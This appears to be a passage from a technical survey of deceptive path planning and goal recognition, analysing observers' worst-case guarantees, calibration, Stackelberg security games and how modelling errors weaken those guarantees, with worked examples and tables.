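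On the street grid, A and B are 10 steps from the start and 10 steps from each other. An actor with a budget of 12 steps could still be going to B as long as the steps it has taken plus its distance to B total no more than 12. While this holds, it can get no closer to A than four steps, at the point one block east of the midpoint between the goals. So once the actor is within three steps of A, the observer knows that its goal is A, whatever strategy the actor uses. Every two steps added to the budget shortens this warning by one step. With a budget of 18, the observer is guaranteed to know the goal only on arrival, and with 20 the actor can walk to A and still have enough steps left to reach B.

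This guarantee needs no prior, no model of the actor's habits and no randomizing. It does depend on a budget the actor really can't exceed, and the warning it provides may be too short to use.

### Calibrated probabilities

An observer is calibrated if, for example, the goals to which it gives a probability of 70% are the true ones 70% of the time. The equilibrium posterior is calibrated only when the actor uses the equilibrium mixture, because Bayes' rule computes the posterior from that mixture. On the crossing map, the observer's posterior for A on the road to X is 0.5. The table shows what happens if the actor changes its mixture while the observer keeps tossing its coin on that road.

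| How often an actor bound for A goes through X | Travelers on that road who are bound for A | Observer's posterior | Observer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 50% | 3.6 |
| Two times in three (equilibrium) | 50% | 50% | 3.6 |
| Always | 60% | 50% | 3.6 |

An observer who follows the progress rule of Rostobaya and colleagues gets the same payoff from an actor bound for A on either road, even when the posterior probability is wrong by 50 percentage points. The observer can therefore use the rule without believing the posterior, which is needed only to show that the observer couldn't do better against the equilibrium actor.

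If the prior is right, an observer can stay calibrated against every actor by always reporting it, but then it learns nothing from watching. More informative probabilities require an estimate of how each type of actor behaves, and the actor can change its behavior after the observer has made that estimate. The learning observer in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* is trained to minimize −log P(true goal) on the journeys it has seen. This training encourages calibrated probabilities if future journeys resemble past ones, but the actor in that study is rewarded for making them different.

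### Why a minimum payoff can be published

Let *x*\* be the observer's equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game and *v* the value of the game. The guarantee is

*u*(*x*\*, *y*) ≥ *v*, for every strategy *y* of the actor

The actor gains nothing by learning *x*\* in advance, because the inequality already covers its best reply to *x*\*. Bernardini and colleagues assume that both sides can run their algorithm independently, and their paper links to the code.

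However, the inequality averages over the observer's random draws, so it can fail if the actor learns the current draw. On the two-goal map, the observer guesses at the start two times in three and otherwise waits, which guarantees it 5/12. An actor who knew the draw would take a short route when the observer was about to guess and a long one when it was about to wait. The observer would then earn 2/3 × 3/8 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/3, which is less than the 3/8 it could secure by always guessing at the start, even if it announced this in advance. A random strategy can therefore be worse than a fixed one if the actor learns the draw.

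How long a random draw must stay secret depends on the game. Bernardini and colleagues' observer draws its whole plan before the journey, so it has to hide the plan until it commits. It could instead choose randomly at each crossing, with probabilities that produce the same overall mixture, and then there would be no plan to discover. In the route game of Rostobaya and colleagues, the actor remembers every past allocation of supplies, but this doesn't help it because the observer makes a new draw after each step.

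A published rule without randomness is safe only if it happens to be optimal, as the progress rule is on an open grid. Always guarding the more valuable of two places is not optimal, so that rule is unsafe to publish.

### Why motives don't matter, and when they do

The guarantee holds whatever the actor's reason for choosing a route, including malice, confusion or a bad map, because the inequality holds for every *y*. Lisý and colleagues similarly note that, even if the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, the solution to their detector game has a guaranteed quality against any adversary, although it may not be the best available.

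But the payoffs in the game must match what the observer values. Ang and colleagues credit the observer with *d* for each step the actor takes and *q* for each step on which the observer guards the right goal. With *d* = *q* = 1, a guaranteed total of 16 could come from a 10-step journey with the right goal guarded on six steps, or from a 16-step journey with the right goal never guarded. An observer that gains nothing from the actor's walking should set *d* to zero before relying on the total.

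When the interests of the two sides are only partly opposed, an observer that knows what the actor wants can do better by committing to a strategy and letting the actor respond. *Stackelberg Security Games*, by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, surveys this approach and gives an example with four places and two guards. The guards have nothing to infer, but the example shows what an observer gains and risks by committing.

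| Payoff if the actor goes there | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor, place unguarded | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Actor, place guarded | −1 | −4 | −4 | −5 |
| Observer, place unguarded | −1 | −2 | −3 | −10 |
| Observer, place guarded | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The observer's best commitment is to guard the four places with probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. The actor then has an expected payoff of 0 at every place, and the standard solution assumes that it breaks the tie in the observer's favor by going to place 1, where the observer loses only 0.5. Sinha and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that the observer can usually shift its probabilities slightly so that the actor strictly prefers the place the observer wants. A zero-sum game doesn't need the assumption, because all of the actor's best replies give the observer the same payoff.

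This commitment is fragile. If the actor values an unguarded place 4 at 10.5 instead of the assumed 10, it goes there, and the observer loses 4.67. The 5% error makes the observer's loss nine times as large. The next table compares the commitment with two more cautious ones.

| How often the observer guards places 1 to 4 | Actor has the assumed payoffs | Actor picks a place at random | Worst case |
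|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 33%, 50%, 67% | −0.50 | −2.08 | −4.67 |
| 29%, 26%, 45%, 100% | −0.71 | −1.53 | −2.00 |
| 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% | −2.00 | −1.25 | −2.00 |

No strategy can guarantee more than −2, since the observer loses 2 at place 4 even if it always guards that place. The strategies in the second and third rows both guarantee −2, so the observer can choose between them according to what it thinks the actor is like without lowering its guarantee. The second row's strategy does 0.21 worse than the first's against the expected actor but 2.67 better in the worst case.

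### What the guarantee takes for granted

The inequality *u*(*x*\*, *y*) ≥ *v* is a theorem about a model, so it protects the observer only to the extent that the model is accurate.

The guarantees depend on the observer having a complete model of the goals and routes. Suppose the two-goal map leaves out a footpath of length 2 from S₁ to *d*₂ and another from S₂ to *d*₁. The observer treats S₁ as proof that the actor is going to *d*₁, so an actor that always takes a footpath makes every commitment after the start wrong. The observer then earns only from its early guesses, 2/3 × 3/8 = 1/4 instead of 5/12. This risk is greatest for methods that work from a list of routes or plans, such as those of Bernardini and colleagues and Lisý and colleagues. Ang and colleagues and Rostobaya and colleagues cover every path on their graph, including loops, so their guarantees can fail in this way only if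 a road is missing from the graph.

Bernardini and colleagues also assume that the actor never changes its goal. If the actor can watch the guard set off for *d*₁ and switch to *d*₂, the guard's early guesses earn nothing, so the equilibrium mixture earns at most 1/12. Always waiting until certain still earns 1/4.

The guarantees depend on how accurately the sensors are modeled. If real reports differ from the modeled ones by a total variation distance of δ, the average payoff changes by at most δ times the difference between the best and worst payoffs. In the example where the actor either floods a server or guesses a password, suppose the low-traffic setting detects guessing 60% of the time instead of the modeled 90%. The observer uses that setting on 24% of occasions, and a detection cuts the actor's payoff from 80 to 40, so the actor can gain about 0.24 × 0.3 × 40 = 2.9 and earn 65.1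 instead of the guaranteed 62.2. Errors can add up over successive steps, and a 1% error per step could change the average payoff of a ten-step journey by nearly 10% of the difference between the best and worst payoffs.

Strategies also differ in how much they rely on sensors. On the two-goal map, guessing at the start uses no observations, so it still guarantees 3/8 if the sensors fail completely. The equilibrium mixture guarantees only 1/24 more when the sensors work, and its payoff can fall to 1/4 if the observer sees nothing after the start.

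If every observer payoff in the model is within *e* of the true one, then *u*′(*x*, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x*, *y*) − *e* for every observer strategy *x* and agent strategy *y*, where *u* is the model's payoff and *u*′ is the true one. Taking the minimum over *y* on both sides shows that a fixed strategy's guarantee falls by at most *e*. A strategy that is optimal in the model can guarantee up to 2*e* less than the best strategy for the true payoffs, because the true value of the game may also be higher than the model's by *e*.

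Bernardini and colleagues' two payoff functions provide an example. Suppose the observer believes that protection is certain from 3 units away, when the true chance is a quarter of the remaining distance. The two functions differ by at most 1/4. The observer then always guesses at the start and expects a payoff of 0.5. It gets 0.375 in the worst case, whereas a strategy based on the true function would have guaranteed 0.417. When payoffs accumulate over a journey, *e* is the error in the total, so small errors at each step can add up to a large one on a long route.

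For a fixed strategy, the guarantee is the average of the amounts it secures against each goal, weighted by the prior. With two goals, an error of δ in the prior of one changes the guarantee by δ times the difference between the two amounts. In Rostobaya and colleagues' 10 × 10 example, the progress rule collects 15 from an actor heading for the first goal and 6 from one heading for the second. If the first goal's prior is assumed to be 0.6, the average is 11.4, but if its true prior is 0.4, the average is 9.6. An actor that can choose its goal will choose the second, and the observer will collect only 6.

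An observer that distrusts its prior over goals can leave it out. In Ang and colleagues' linear program, this means replacing the weighted sum in the objective with a single variable *w* and adding the condition *w* ≤ V(*g*, *s*₀) for every goal *g*. The program then maximizes the observer's lowest payoff across the goals. This guarantee is lower than it would be under a correct prior, but it holds whatever the probabilities of the goals.

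A strategy that is not quite optimal has a lower guarantee, and the observer can find out how much lower by computing the actor's best reply. Lisý and colleagues state that their search bounds how far its strategy is from optimal even before it converges, but the bound they cite is for a single repeated choice, not for a game with several steps. Ang and colleagues' linear program gives an exact guarantee for its model.

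These deductions add up. An observer that allows 0.01 for the solver, 0.02 for its payoffs and 0.03 for its sensors can guarantee only about 0.36 on the two-goal map. Always guessing at the start guarantees nearly as much and needs neither the solver nor the sensors.

### How cautious should the observer be?

An observer that plays an equilibrium strategy also gives up gains against careless actors. On the two-goal map, it earns 5/12 against any mixture of the listed routes. If it knew that the actor always took short routes, it could wait and earn 1/2, a fifth more.

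Sinha and colleagues write that adversaries in settings such as poaching and illegal fishing can't be expected to be completely strategic, so models of real behavior play an important part. One common model makes the probability that the actor chooses place *t* proportional to exp(*w*ₜ*c*ₜ + *a*ₜ), where *c*ₜ is how often the guard covers the place and *a*ₜ is its attractiveness. Researchers learn the constants from data, and *w*ₜ is negative because coverage deters the actor. Their survey also describes methods that learn the best strategy against a rational actor with unknown payoffs by trying a moderate number of strategies on it. These methods work if the actor responds honestly to each trial rather than pretending to have other payoffs.

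The disagreement is about how likely the actor is to adapt. Suppose that with probability ρ the actor on the two-goal map learns the observer's strategy and replies to it, and otherwise takes short routes. Always waiting then earns 1/2 − ρ/4 on average, which is more than 5/12 only if ρ is below 1/3. Always waiting may be a reasonable bet in a first encounter with a hurried thief, but it probably isn't against an organization that sends someone every month.

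The observer doesn't have to choose one extreme. It can follow the strategy that exploits careless actors with probability λ and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. If the exploiting strategy earns *b* against the expected actor and *w* in the worst case, the mixture earns at least

(1 − λ)*v* + λ*b* against the expected actor

(1 − λ)*v* + λ*w* against any actor

On the two-goal map, *v* = 5/12, *b* = 1/2 and *w* = 1/4. At λ = 1/4, the observer earns 0.4375 against an actor that takes short routes and at least 0.375 against any actor. Any gain against the short-route actor lowers the guarantee by twice as much.

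In larger games, the observer can usually improve on a mixture of two fixed strategies. It sets a tolerance ε and solves a linear program for the strategy that earns the most against the expected actor while earning at least *v* − ε against every route. The result is never worse than a simple mixture with the same tolerance, since the program also considers that mixture.

A third compromise preserves the observer's guarantee over a series of encounters, because the observer risks only its earlier gains above *v*. It keeps an account that starts at zero. After each encounter, it calculates its strategy's expected payoff against the route the actor took, subtracts *v*, and adds the result to the account. In the next encounter, it may use any strategy whose worst-case expected payoff is at least *v* minus the account. The account therefore never becomes negative, so the observer's expected total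 over *T* encounters is at least *Tv*.

Suppose the guard that loses 3 at an unguarded A and 1 at an unguarded B must also protect a place C, where it would lose only 0.25. The equilibrium guard never goes to C and loses 0.75 on average if the actor goes to A or B. Going to C is therefore a mistake by the actor, and it saves the guard 0.5. The guard can then stand at A for the next two encounters and still average a loss of at most 0.75 over all three, because standing at A loses at most 1, or 0.25 more than usual, each time. If the actor goes to A in one of those encounters, the guard saves another 0.75.

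On the two-goal map, every listed route gives the equilibrium observer exactly 5/12, so the actor cannot make a mistake that would give the observer a surplus to risk. To exploit a careless actor there, the observer has to lower its guarantee. The regret-based learning rules of the previous section take this risk automatically and limit it to their error term.

When the uncertainty is about payoffs, Sinha and colleagues list two other criteria from robust optimization. Under maximin robustness, the observer chooses the strategy that does best under the worst payoffs consistent with what it knows. Under minimax regret, which is often less pessimistic, it chooses the strategy that minimizes the largest possible shortfall from what it would have earned had it known the true payoffs.

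### Who played the opponent in the tests?

A guarantee has to hold against the worst-case opponent, so testing one means fixing the observer's strategy and searching for the actor that does best against it. The table shows what the published tests did instead.

| Test | Opponents | Loss to a best-responding actor |
|---|---|---|
| Lisý and colleagues | Five plans that the same search had sampled | Not measured |
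| Ang and colleagues | None, only values from the solvers | Part of the linear program |
| Bernardini and colleagues | Apparently the actor strategy from the same solver | Computable in each round, not reported |
| Rostobaya and colleagues | Equilibrium, ambiguous and exaggerated routes | Follows from the theory for the progress rule, not measured for the greedy observer |
| *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* | Fixed planners and actors that kept learning | A lower estimate, from particular learning methods |

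Such an experiment is least necessary for Ang and colleagues and for Rostobaya and colleagues, because their theory already identifies the actor's best reply. Their guarantees depend on proofs, although Rostobaya and colleagues omit the proofs of several lemmas and offer them on request. The missing experiment matters most for Lisý and colleagues' observer and for neural-network observers, whose worst case nobody knows in advance.

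Karabag and colleagues measured how much an observer loses to an actor that tries to exploit it, but their actor planned only one step ahead.

Human adversaries are almost absent from these studies. In Dragan and colleagues' studies, people observed while a robot deceived them. Jacquemet and Koessler's participants hid information, but from other people, in an abstract game. Le, Singh and Miller (2021) come closer, noting that people may act or look around ambiguously on purpose, which makes recognition harder. The map in their first study has a real goal, a bogus goal and a wall, and they contrast where people's eyes rest naturally with where they rest when people are trying to deceive.

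If the model is right, neither a person nor a program can push an equilibrium observer below its guaranteed value. People are useful opponents because they may find options the model omits, such as a footpath, whereas a program that searches for the best reply considers only the routes, sensors and goals it has been given.
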